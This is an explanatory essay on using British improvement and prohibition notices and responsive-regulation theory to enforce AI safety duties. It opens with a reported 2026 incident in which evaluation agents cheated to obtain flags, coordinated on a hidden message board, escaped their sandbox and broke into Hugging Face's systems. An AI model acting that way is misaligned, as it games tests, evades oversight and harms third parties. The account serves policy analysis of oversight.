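# Improvement and prohibition notices as tools for enforcing AI safety duties

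## Safety duties and the two ways to enforce them

Improvement and prohibition notices are written orders that a health and safety inspector in Great Britain can serve on a business without first going to court. An improvement notice requires the business to remedy a breach of safety law by a stated date, and a prohibition notice requires it to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. Parliament created both in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act), with factories, farms and building sites in mind. An incident at an American AI company in the summer of 2026 gave people a reason to ask whether officials should have similar powers for advanced AI.

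### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line) must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without many of the safeguards it applies to its products, to see the models' full ability.

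OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software, and used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of the activity came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already got their flags by cheating. They kept going because they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

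OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI chose which dates they could cover and could redact anything non-public. Its own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope, as was the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had cut nothing important to those conclusions except where noted. They also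 disclosed in a footnote that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, a worry that an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have.

OpenAI had several chances to stop sooner, and these are the part of the record most relevant to stop orders. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic knocked out the software service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI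 noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

Halting the model also took a while, even though OpenAI was acting on its own systems and had good reason to hurry. It stopped the evaluation soon after the alert of 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload on that family of models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another copy from the same family that was still running.

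Officials responded in two ways. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI made its role public, two members of the US House of Representatives put forward a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, asking a judge to order changes in how the company operates (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

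### What a general duty requires

A safety law can require a specific precaution, such as a guard on a particular machine, or it can impose a general duty to keep risk as low as is reasonable. A general duty leaves the method to the duty holder, the person or company that owes the duty. Section 2 of the 1974 Act imposes a general duty on employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards members of the public whom the business may put at risk. Myers (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, describes these sections as translating into criminal law the duty of care that judges had developed over many years in civil cases.

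The words "reasonably practicable" have a settled meaning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way, Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The duty holder must take the precaution unless those burdens are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, a company on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

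American law mostly works through negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which means the care that a prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Florida pleaded negligence, among other claims, when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) recorded. The best-known attempt to make the standard exact comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution when

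B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. American courts use this as a guide and no more than that.

The British test favours safety more than Hand's formula does. Suppose a precaution costs £150,000 and removes a 1% chance of a £10 million loss, which is an expected loss of £100,000. The company could leave the precaution out under Hand's formula but probably not under British law, because a cost of one and a half times the expected loss is hard to call grossly disproportionate. But British courts have never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and in most real cases nobody knows the probability of the loss to within a factor of ten.

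Both standards therefore need someone to apply them to the particular case, and the July incident shows how much room there is for argument. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. Before July it ran these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in question. One could argue that a duty to do what is reasonably practicable required them there, since the company had already built the tool and later concluded that its current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then tuned the monitor with the incident in view, so that estimate is probably too favorable. Other precautions are harder to judge. OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut their tendency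 to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the purpose of the test was to see what they would do without such restraints. A monitor that only watches would not have spoiled the measurement, so the case for requiring one looks strong, but only once somebody has thought the matter through.

The monitor was a cheap precaution that would not have interfered with the test, so a duty to do what is reasonably practicable very likely required it.

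In June 2026, though, only OpenAI's own staff were applying any such standard to the run. A court applies a general duty after harm has occurred, whereas an inspector can apply it earlier. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. An inspector could have imposed much the same requirement through a legally binding improvement notice with a deadline.

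### The Robens committee's case for notices

The idea of giving inspectors this power came from a committee under Lord Robens, which the British government appointed in May 1970 and which reported in 1972. Its main conclusion was that outside agencies face "severe practical limits" in raising standards by what it called negative regulation, and that firms needed to regulate themselves better. *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to a Queensland parliamentary committee, reproduces this passage and the report's passages on prosecution.

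Inspectors told the committee that they valued the threat of prosecution and the bad local publicity it brought. The committee accepted this, but judged that the long process from investigation to fine was "not a very effective way of producing an early remedy". Few breaches were clear-cut and few came from reckless indifference, so the criminal law suited them badly. Preparing cases also took up inspectors' time, and when a firm did deserve punishment, the fines were too small to matter to a large one. Ministers were meanwhile bringing more prosecutions, with the number rising from 928 in 1968 to 1,527 in 1972, according to Hansard (1973), the record of debates in Parliament.

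The committee wanted to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. For most other cases, Myers quotes it as saying that "administrative sanctions of a constructive nature are to be preferred". It meant improvement notices and conditional prohibition notices, which inspectors would issue and firms could challenge before a tribunal. It also asked for higher fines. The notices are constructive because they aim to get the machine repaired, whereas a fine punishes a past breach and may leave the machine as it was. Before 1974, inspectors could already seek a court order for the same purpose, but Myers recalls that the procedure was so slow and laborious that it produced only a handful of orders a year.

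Myers and his collaborators are former staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that grew out of the committee's work, and they say that others may see the history differently. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* acknowledges critics who have called the Robens philosophy naive and misconceived. That criticism is stronger against the committee's faith in self-regulation than against the notices, which exist for cases where a firm's own management has failed. Myers also objects to the word "administrative", because disobeying a notice is a crime.

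### An inspector's order and a judge's order

In Britain, an inspector is an official whom a safety regulator appoints in writing, with legal powers to enter premises, examine what goes on there and serve notices. Under section 19 of the 1974 Act, the written appointment must list the inspector's powers, and the inspector must show it on request. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*, a page of guidance for its inspectors, tells them to record their reasons for every enforcement decision and to handle evidence with care, because the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution. A firm that objects to a notice must appeal to a tribunal.

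An American state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, must first go to court, file a complaint and persuade a judge to grant an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In urgent cases the judge may grant a preliminary injunction before trial. Until a judge rules, the company can carry on as before.

The two routes differ in who has to go to court and in what happens in the meantime. A suit gives the company an independent hearing before anyone can bind it, which protects it from an official who is mistaken or has political motives. With a notice, the same inspector finds the breach and orders the remedy, and a wrong order can seriously harm a business before a tribunal corrects it. But a notice is faster. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, long after the company had shut the model down.

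But an inspector would have needed to know about the danger, and OpenAI did not know about it during the attack itself. A notice could have made a difference on 27 June or 5 July, when the company's staff had alerts in front of them, if they had told the inspector or the inspector had been on the premises.

What such an order would cover also depends on the meaning of "frontier model" and "deployment". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify such models by the amount of computing used to train them. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the developer's own company. People often overlook internal use, which mattered in this case. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, announced that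 15 states wanted answers and described the model as one that OpenAI had released. By OpenAI's account, the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so a power limited to public releases would not have covered it.

OpenAI has since given its own staff a power similar to a prohibition notice. When the most severe kind of alert comes in, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But these responders work for the company whose research they interrupt. Could an outside official use a notice to correct or halt the deployment of a frontier model, under the powers that exist in 2026 or those that legislators have proposed, and should any official be able to?

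## The enforcement pyramid and the reasoning behind it

Whether an official should hold such a power depends partly on when the official would use it. An inspector who finds a breach may be able to give advice, serve a notice, prosecute or close the business, and the law usually leaves the choice to the inspector. The best-known theory of how to choose is responsive regulation, under which a regulator starts with persuasion and then escalates or relents according to how the firm behaves. The standard statement of the theory is *Responsive Regulation* by Ayres and Braithwaite (1992). They wanted to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and those who thought persuasion works.

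### From persuasion to closure

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's options in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. The width of each level represents its share of enforcement activity, so most cases end near the bottom and very few reach the top. These six levels are only an example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking. Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than about the specific measures in it.

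When a firm refuses to comply, the regulator moves up the pyramid, giving the firm a warning and time to put things right before each step. When the firm reforms, the regulator moves back down and treats it as law-abiding again.

Notices belong in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, gives Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 as an example of a well-structured pyramid. Between a warning and a prosecution, the Irish regulator can issue a compliance notice, obtain a written undertaking, make a prohibition order or demand a fixed payment. Britain's improvement notice sits at about the same level. The prohibition notice is harder to place, since Ayres and Braithwaite put a shutdown above prosecution and Scott's Irish pyramid has prohibition orders below it. The difference probably depends on how much the order stops, since losing the use of one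 machine for a week costs a firm far less than losing the plant.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm must write its own rules, and the state approves them and punishes breaches. The government writes detailed rules itself only after trying both. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after a severe alert is, for now, plain self-regulation. Under enforced self-regulation, an inspector could enforce it.

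### Why persuasion comes first

One argument for persuasion is that it is cheaper than litigation. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, "spend more time in court than in mines". Punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes in the wording of rules, which the state then tries to close with ever narrower rules. Where technology changes quickly, detailed rules cannot keep up, and the regulator has to rely on persuasion.

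Braithwaite spent years interviewing managers in mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and concluded that most of them wanted both to make money and to do the right thing, in proportions that varied with the situation. Some nursing homes agreed to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Managers like these resent an inspector who treats them as cheats, and may stop trying. But firms that care only about profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

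The threat also helps people inside the firm. Braithwaite often saw mine safety managers take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist that the company fix it. Some safety staff at AI companies might welcome an inspector for the same reason.

Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that a regulator does best when it has severe sanctions but rarely uses them. They criticise the US workplace safety agency because its inspectors routinely imposed small fines and had nothing serious in reserve, which annoyed firms without frightening them.

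### The compliance game

A different line of reasoning leads to the same advice without assuming that anyone acts from conscience. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) treats the firm and the regulator as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

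Scholz built his model on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, and he used two pollution cases in California to illustrate how cooperation benefits both firms and regulators. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a change to the production process, which by his rough figures cut emissions by 100 tons a year at a cost of $2 million. In the other, they fought over a similar rule, and the firm spent more than $3 million a year to cut at most 75 tons. But a firm with a lenient regulator can save even more by quietly doing less than it promised.

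The usual textbook numbers for such a game give the firm these payoffs in each round:

| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the two meet only once, the firm should evade, because 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. Cooperation becomes possible when they expect to meet again, and it is more likely the more the firm cares about later rounds. The firm's discount factor, d, measures this as the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reflects both the firm's cost of capital and the chance of another round. Scholz assumed a cost of capital of 20% a year, which makes d about 0.8 if another round is certain. If the firm sees only a three-in-four chance of another round, d drops to about 0.6.

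Suppose that the regulator answers any evasion by being tough for ever. A firm that always complies gets 3 every time. A firm that evades gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round after that. The later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today, which equals the gain of 2 when d is 0.5. Compliance therefore pays if

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

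Permanent punishment has an obvious drawback. Once it begins, the firm gains nothing by reforming, and the two sides stay hostile for good. Scholz preferred tit for tat, in which the regulator starts out lenient and from then on does whatever the firm did in the previous round. But a regulator that forgives can be cheated in another way. The firm can evade, comply for one round while the regulator punishes it, and evade again as soon as the regulator relents. It then gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Compared with steady compliance, it gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so compliance pays only if 3d is at least 2:

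d ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = (5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 2/3

A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 would comply under the threat of permanent punishment but would cheat a regulator that forgives. How much forgiveness raises the discount factor needed for compliance depends on the payoffs. With the ones Scholz used, costs to the firm of $1 million to $4 million, the threshold is 0.5 with or without forgiveness. Forgiveness also lets a punished firm restore cooperation. A firm under punishment gets 1 in each round if it stays hostile. If it complies, it gets 0 once and 3 from then on, which is better whenever its discount factor is above 1/3.

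A severe sanction helps because it lowers both thresholds in these formulas. If tougher penalties reduce P from 1 to −3, the first threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If they reduce S from 0 to −3, the second falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Firms that would have risked a small fine now comply, and the regulator rarely has to impose the severe sanction.

Ayres and Braithwaite adopted Scholz's game and added the pyramid's levels. With a single fixed penalty, a firm may still find it cheaper to drag out negotiations than to comply at once. If the penalty and the number of inspections rise the longer the firm holds out, delaying is no longer cheaper than complying.

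### When the middle levels are missing

All of this assumes that the regulator would impose the sanction. A penalty of 100 that a regulator imposes in 1% of cases costs a cheating firm 1 on average, while a penalty of 10 that it imposes half the time costs 5. Regulators often have only severe penalties that they rarely impose. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. For all but the most extraordinary offences, this is politically impossible and would seem unjust to most people, so the agency does nothing, and the stations know it won't act. Similarly, juries may refuse to convict if they think the fixed sentence is excessive.

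Ayres and Braithwaite make the point more exactly with an example. Five offences, A to E, rise in seriousness, and the law provides only two punishments, which suit C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because both punishments are too harsh for them. Both are too mild for E, so a bold firm may profit from it even after being caught. The regulator needs at least three more sanctions.

Scott calls the result a "broken pyramid" and thinks it may be worse than having no formal sanctions at all. Some British watchdogs over public bodies, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, had no power to punish but still built a modest pyramid out of advice, warnings and bad publicity.

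One finding in *Responsive Regulation* fits awkwardly with this. Braithwaite had helped survey 96 Australian regulators, and a group of them had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, or even prosecuted. Ayres and Braithwaite took this as a sign that big powers allow a regulator to rely on persuasion. However, the group included the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose big power was to revoke licences. An agency that never uses its one big power may be so feared that it doesn't need to, or it may be unable to. The survey did not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it could not show which explanation was right.

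An enforcement pyramid would not work if an official's only power were to shut down a frontier model. Businesses and public services rely on the leading models, so a minister would be very unlikely to take one offline over a skipped safety test. The minister could much more easily order the developer to run the test by the end of the month, so the developer would have more reason to expect that order.

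### Objections to the theory

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, regard the pyramid as a considerable advance but list many problems with it. One is that firms differ. Some pay little attention to regulators because competition or the culture of their industry matters more to them. Others want to comply but do not know how. Starting with advice wastes time if the regulator already knows that most of the trouble comes from firms that ignore it.

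Ayres and Braithwaite answer that regulators seldom know beforehand what type of firm they are dealing with. The same company can look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, depending on who handles the matter, and its response to a first request is a better guide than its reputation. Baldwin and Black record that Braithwaite later conceded some of the point. He still began with negotiation, but he then matched the next step to the type of firm: more negotiation for the well-meaning, deterrence for the calculating, and removal of the licence for those too incompetent or irrational to respond to either. The change is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on the inspector's opinion of the firm, which is easier to dispute than the firm's most recent conduct.

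Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms can always interpret a regulator's signals. The theory works best with one regulator and one firm. When they studied enforcement by the British environment department in 2005, they found that the department, local councils and the police shared responsibility for illegal waste dumping. A firm that receives different demands from each cannot tell which is escalating or why. Similarly, after the Hugging Face break-in, several states and members of Congress each responded in their own way. The remedy is mostly organisational. One inspectorate can take the lead and, as Scott recommends, publish its enforcement policy so that firms know what to expect.

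Publication helps less with the complaint that persuasion turns into leniency. Scott reports that the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte see Britain's version of responsive enforcement as part of a neoliberal programme that favours soft measures even where a firm deserves harsher ones. Ayres and Braithwaite take this danger seriously, and their mathematics shows that a regulator can become lenient by giving a fairly small weight to the firm's interests. Suppose the regulator's payoffs mirror the firm's, so that it gets 0 when a firm exploits its leniency and 1 when the two sides fight. If it also gives some weight, a, to the firm's interests, being exploited is worth 5a to it, because the firm gets 5. Once a passes 0.2, the regulator would rather be exploited than fight, and it stops punishing evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite think that failure to retaliate against cheats is probably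 the main problem in regulation as it is practised.

Their remedy is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the right to prosecute if the regulator will not. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, argues that without such a party money will capture and corrupt the regulator. So the theory's defenders and critics agree about the danger. Adopting the pyramid without the third party is cheaper and politically easier, but it leaves a government with no good reply to Tombs and Whyte.

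Lawyers also object that the pyramid punishes firms for their attitude. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who points out that a firm that causes widespread harm and then cooperates may get off lightly, while one that commits a minor breach and argues about it faces increasingly severe sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite would limit this with a maximum legal penalty for each offence and a right of appeal to independent courts. Those limits protect the firm that argues, but they don't prevent lenient treatment of a cooperative firm that has done great harm.

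For AI, the most important objection to the pyramid comes from Baldwin and Black, who write that where a failure could be catastrophic, working up step by step may not be feasible and the regulator may have to go straight to a high level. Ayres and Braithwaite do allow exceptions to starting low. If a regulator will deal with a profit-seeking firm only once, persuasion will fail because the regulator will have no later chance to punish the firm. Even then, they would reserve immediate punishment for the most serious offences, on the ground that the state lacks the resources to do more. They also accept that persuasion and fines fail with the rare organisation that would rather close than obey, and that the regulator has to put it out of business. Neither exception deals with the damage a firm might do while the regulator is still persuading it. Braithwaite's summary, though, describes starting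 low as a presumption, which a strong enough reason can override, and a serious chance of mass casualties would surely be such a reason.

The 1974 Act deals with this by tying the prohibition notice to the risk of serious injury rather than the firm's record. An inspector can stop work in a dangerous trench even if the builder has never broken a rule and is happy to cooperate, so the notice need not imply bad faith. That may also ease another of Baldwin and Black's worries, that punishment damages relations and makes it hard for the regulator to move back down the pyramid.

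### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Legal scholars have begun to apply the pyramid to AI. In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) sorts the tools of AI governance from softer to harder and from collaborative to adversarial, and urges regulators to consider the whole range. This pyramid classifies tools, but an enforcement pyramid also needs a rule for moving from one tool to another. The rule in responsive regulation works only if firms and the regulator are in roughly the position Scholz described.

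In some ways frontier AI companies suit the enforcement pyramid very well. The survey of Australian regulators found that enforcement was more cooperative where the regulator oversaw few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors repeatedly visited the same companies, and where many inspectors had worked in the industry themselves. An inspectorate for frontier models could easily meet all these conditions, because only a handful of companies train such models and many of the people who can judge their safety work have worked for one of them. Having few firms should also make each sanction more effective, since Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine on one plant strongly raised the regulator's credibility with all plants.

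But Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The usual protection is to rotate inspectors between companies, but that breaks up the relationships that made cooperation possible, and it would be difficult with so few companies. The outside researchers who investigated the July incident were at OpenAI for only six days and still felt some pressure not to put companies off. An inspector who spent years there would probably feel more. Frontier AI therefore needs the third party more than most industries do, but trade secrets and security would make it harder to show that party everything the inspector sees.

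Firms and inspectors would have to start meeting regularly, which would help a good deal. If a firm has a cost of capital of 20% a year and meets its inspector once a month, its discount factor from one meeting to the next is about 0.985, far above either threshold.

The speed of the technology favours persuasion over detailed rules, for the reason Ayres and Braithwaite gave, but it also raises the reward for cheating. Suppose a company believes a lead of a few months will decide who dominates the market, so that evading once is worth 10 instead of 5. The threat of permanent punishment then works only if d is at least 7/9, or about 0.78. Tit for tat would need a discount factor of 7/3, which is impossible because d cannot exceed 1. Even a perfectly patient company would do better to cheat, take its punishment and cheat again. To make tit for tat work, the regulator would have to make the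 punishment round much worse. With S at −10, the threshold falls to 7/13, or about 0.54. A fine that would ruin a builder might not ruin an AI company, whereas an order delaying a release for a few months would take away the lead the company had cheated to gain.

Scholz also assumed that each side learns at the end of every round what the other has done. In July OpenAI learned of the attack late, and an inspector who relied on the company's reports would have learned no sooner. The staff who let the test run continue in June had misjudged an alert rather than defied anyone. Tit for tat does little to prevent honest mistakes, because punishing them does not make people better at spotting danger. An inspector who found that a company was misreading its alerts would do more good by ordering it to fix its procedures by a set date.

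Tit for tat is least suited to harm that nobody can undo. It works because the regulator can tolerate being exploited once and punish the firm in the next round. A regulator cannot tolerate even one evasion that could help someone make a biological weapon. The same problem arises if the company publishes a model's weights, the parameters that allow anyone to run the model, because other people will keep copies whatever the company does later. In such cases an inspector would have to judge the danger in advance and stop the activity before the company had done anything to deserve punishment.

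## From advice to improvement notice: ordering a correction

Few of the breaches that British inspectors find are that dangerous, and an inspector usually starts by talking to the manager. On the railways, inspectors normally enforce safety standards by giving advice and only sometimes serve a notice, according to the Office of Rail and Road's page *Improvement notices*.

### Advice and the notification of contravention

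One breach occurred at BT Fleet, a company with a vehicle workshop. The trade magazine Building reported that an employee there was injured while lifting a tyre onto a tyre-changing machine. Regulations from 1992 require employers to avoid hazardous lifting by hand where they reasonably can. An inspector who saw staff lifting tyres like this could advise the manager to buy a hoist or train them better. Such advice has no legal force, so a manager who ignores it commits no new offence, but the company is still in breach of its duty to its workers and HSE could prosecute it for that.

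If the breach is serious enough to put in writing, the inspector can send a notification of contravention, a letter that identifies the law the company has broken. Witan Solicitors' *HSE Investigations and Enforcement Actions* notes that the letter does not in itself require the company to correct anything. But it does lead to a charge called the fee for intervention. According to British Safety Council's *fee for intervention goes up 20 per cent*, employers in material breach of the law have had to pay since October 2012 for the time HSE spends finding the breach, helping to correct it, investigating and taking enforcement action. HSE's *What is FFI?* gives the rate for 2024/25 as £174 an hour, and HSE has charged £188 since 1 April 2026. A case that took 15 hours would now cost the company £2,820.

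The company can dispute the invoice before a panel independent of HSE. According to Designing Buildings Wiki's *Fee for intervention FFI*, HSE introduced this arrangement in 2017 after an application for judicial review. For a large company the fee is trivial, and the letter probably matters more as proof that management knew about the breach.

### What section 21 requires

An improvement notice adds a legal obligation to act. Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can serve one if, in their opinion, a person is breaking a health and safety provision, or has broken one in circumstances that make the breach likely to continue or happen again. The second case would cover a workshop that has no hoist and has trained no one, even if nobody is lifting a tyre on the day of the visit. It does not cover a past breach that the company has put right and is unlikely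 to repeat, for which HSE can only prosecute.

HSE's *Conditions for a valid notice* requires an inspector's opinion to be considered and based on reasonable grounds. Before serving a notice, inspectors must decide whether their evidence would survive an appeal. They may want to take photographs and statements first, because people may not cooperate afterwards.

The notice must name the provision the inspector thinks the company is breaking. HSE warns inspectors against adding further provisions as a "catch all", since each one needs its own evidence and gives the company another ground of appeal. Each notice should also deal with only one requirement. If a machine needs a guard and the staff need a system for using the guard properly, the inspector should serve two notices.

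The inspector must give reasons, and repeating the words of the regulation is not enough. The company should be able to read the notice and know what it has done wrong.

Finally, the notice must require the company to remedy the breach within a stated period, which cannot end before the 21 days allowed for an appeal. HSE's *Drafting notices* calls for the shortest realistic period, taking into account how long new equipment takes to arrive and whether the company already knew of the breach. The inspector should discuss the date with the company before setting it.

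This minimum makes an improvement notice too slow for an emergency. In the July 2026 incident, the attack on Hugging Face ended 16 days after the monitoring alert of 27 June. If an inspector had served OpenAI with an improvement notice on the day of the alert, the company could have waited until 17 July to comply. Only a prohibition notice, which can take effect at once, would have been fast enough.

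The remedy must also be something the company can finish. HSE's *Types of notice* gives the example of a machine guard. An inspector can order a company to fit one by a certain date but cannot order it to keep the guard in good condition, because that task has no end. The inspector can, however, order the company to set up a maintenance system by that date. Most failures in a complicated business come from poor upkeep or inattention, so ordering systems like this lets inspectors address many more problems than the rule seems to allow.

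### The schedule of remedial steps

Section 23 of the Act lets the inspector add directions on how to remedy the breach. Inspectors put these in a schedule attached to the notice. The Act makes the schedule optional, but HSE wants one in every improvement notice unless there is a very good reason to leave it out. The directions can refer to an approved code of practice, which is official guidance on how to comply with a particular set of duties. They can also offer the company a choice of remedies, and HSE's standard wording always allows "any other equally effective measures".

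An inspector may not use a notice to demand more than the law does, because section 21 only gives inspectors the power to have breaches remedied. Once the company has done what the law requires, there is no breach left. For buildings, the Act also sets an explicit limit. The inspector cannot ask for more than the building regulations would require of a new building, unless the provision in question is itself stricter. An inspector who thinks a company should do better than the legal minimum can say so in a covering letter, but must make clear that the letter is only guidance.

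In *BT Fleet Ltd v McKenna* (2005), the schedule to an inspector's improvement notice told the company to provide mechanical lifting aids or use "any other equally effective means". On appeal, HSE conceded that it was not reasonable to insist on lifting aids, and the tribunal tried to save the notice by adding training as an acceptable remedy. The High Court cancelled the notice because nobody reading it could have known that training would satisfy the inspector. The trouble was that the only remedy the inspector had named was one the company did not have to adopt. The phrase alone was probably not the problem, since HSE still uses almost the same one.

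An inspector can withdraw an improvement notice before the deadline, for example because it contains a mistake or because new facts have emerged. The inspector can also extend the deadline, even after it has passed, if no appeal is pending. HSE discourages late extensions without compelling reasons. It suggests that inspectors visit shortly before the deadline, when they can still grant more time, and plan a second visit with a colleague immediately afterwards to collect evidence if the company has done nothing.

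### Appeal and suspension

A company can appeal to an employment tribunal, a court that mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. Under section 24 of the 1974 Act, the tribunal can cancel the notice or affirm it, with or without changes, and can appoint assessors to help. HSE's *Notice of appeal* adds that the tribunal may accept a late appeal if the company could not reasonably have met the 21-day limit.

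An appeal against an improvement notice automatically suspends the notice until the tribunal has dealt with the appeal, whereas a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Parliament evidently thought that a company could delay a repair while it argued, but should not carry on with something that might kill someone. If the deadline passes during the appeal and the company loses, the tribunal can set a new date. If the company instead withdraws its appeal after the deadline, it may be in breach at once. The automatic suspension also gives companies a reason to appeal just to gain time, and HSE recognises that an appeal may make an improvement notice ineffective on a short construction job.

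HSE's guidance is not entirely consistent about who bears the burden of proof. Its instruction on drafting requires HSE to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the inspector served the notice properly, while its enforcement guide puts the burden on the duty holder. Read together, they probably mean that HSE has to show that it had grounds for the notice, and the duty holder then has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

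Appeals sometimes get notices cancelled. In *Mr B Singh v HSE*, heard in August 2021, the Employment Tribunal cancelled four of five improvement notices by consent and affirmed the other. Some companies appeal even after they have done the work, because notices are public and may lose them business. HSE's *Register of convictions and notices* covers notices from the last five years.

### Failing to comply

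Disobeying an improvement notice is a crime. Under the 1974 Act, the maximum penalty in a higher court is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The £20,000 limit on fines in magistrates' courts in England and Wales was removed in 2015. Breaching the general duty itself carries the same maximum penalties.

A notice simplifies prosecution because the court only has to decide whether the company did what the notice required by the deadline, rather than work out everything it might reasonably have done. HSE's *Failure to comply* says that prosecution should normally follow a breach of a notice, and lists three reasons it might fail: the inspector did not serve the notice properly, the wording was too confusing to follow, or the court thinks the company did comply. After a conviction, the court can itself order the company to fix the problem.

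Fines can be small. Fava reported in *£12k fine for ignoring improvement notices* that a Lincolnshire metal fabrication company had to pay a £12,000 fine and £1,740.40 in costs for failing to comply with three notices. At £4,000 a notice, paying the fine might well be cheaper for a company than buying new equipment.

Managers may worry more about their own position. HSE's *Service of notices* tells inspectors to bring a notice to the attention of a senior manager or director if the company has a history of non-compliance or the remedy will need extensive resources, since this may help HSE prosecute that person later. Inspectors should also give a copy to employees or their representatives. This gives the workforce a small part of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for a third party, because the people at risk know what the inspector has ordered and the deadline for doing it.

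The Act exempts the Crown, which includes government departments. Inspectors can serve Crown bodies with a "Crown notice" in the same form, but it does not bind them and HSE cannot prosecute them for ignoring it.

### The MWH notice

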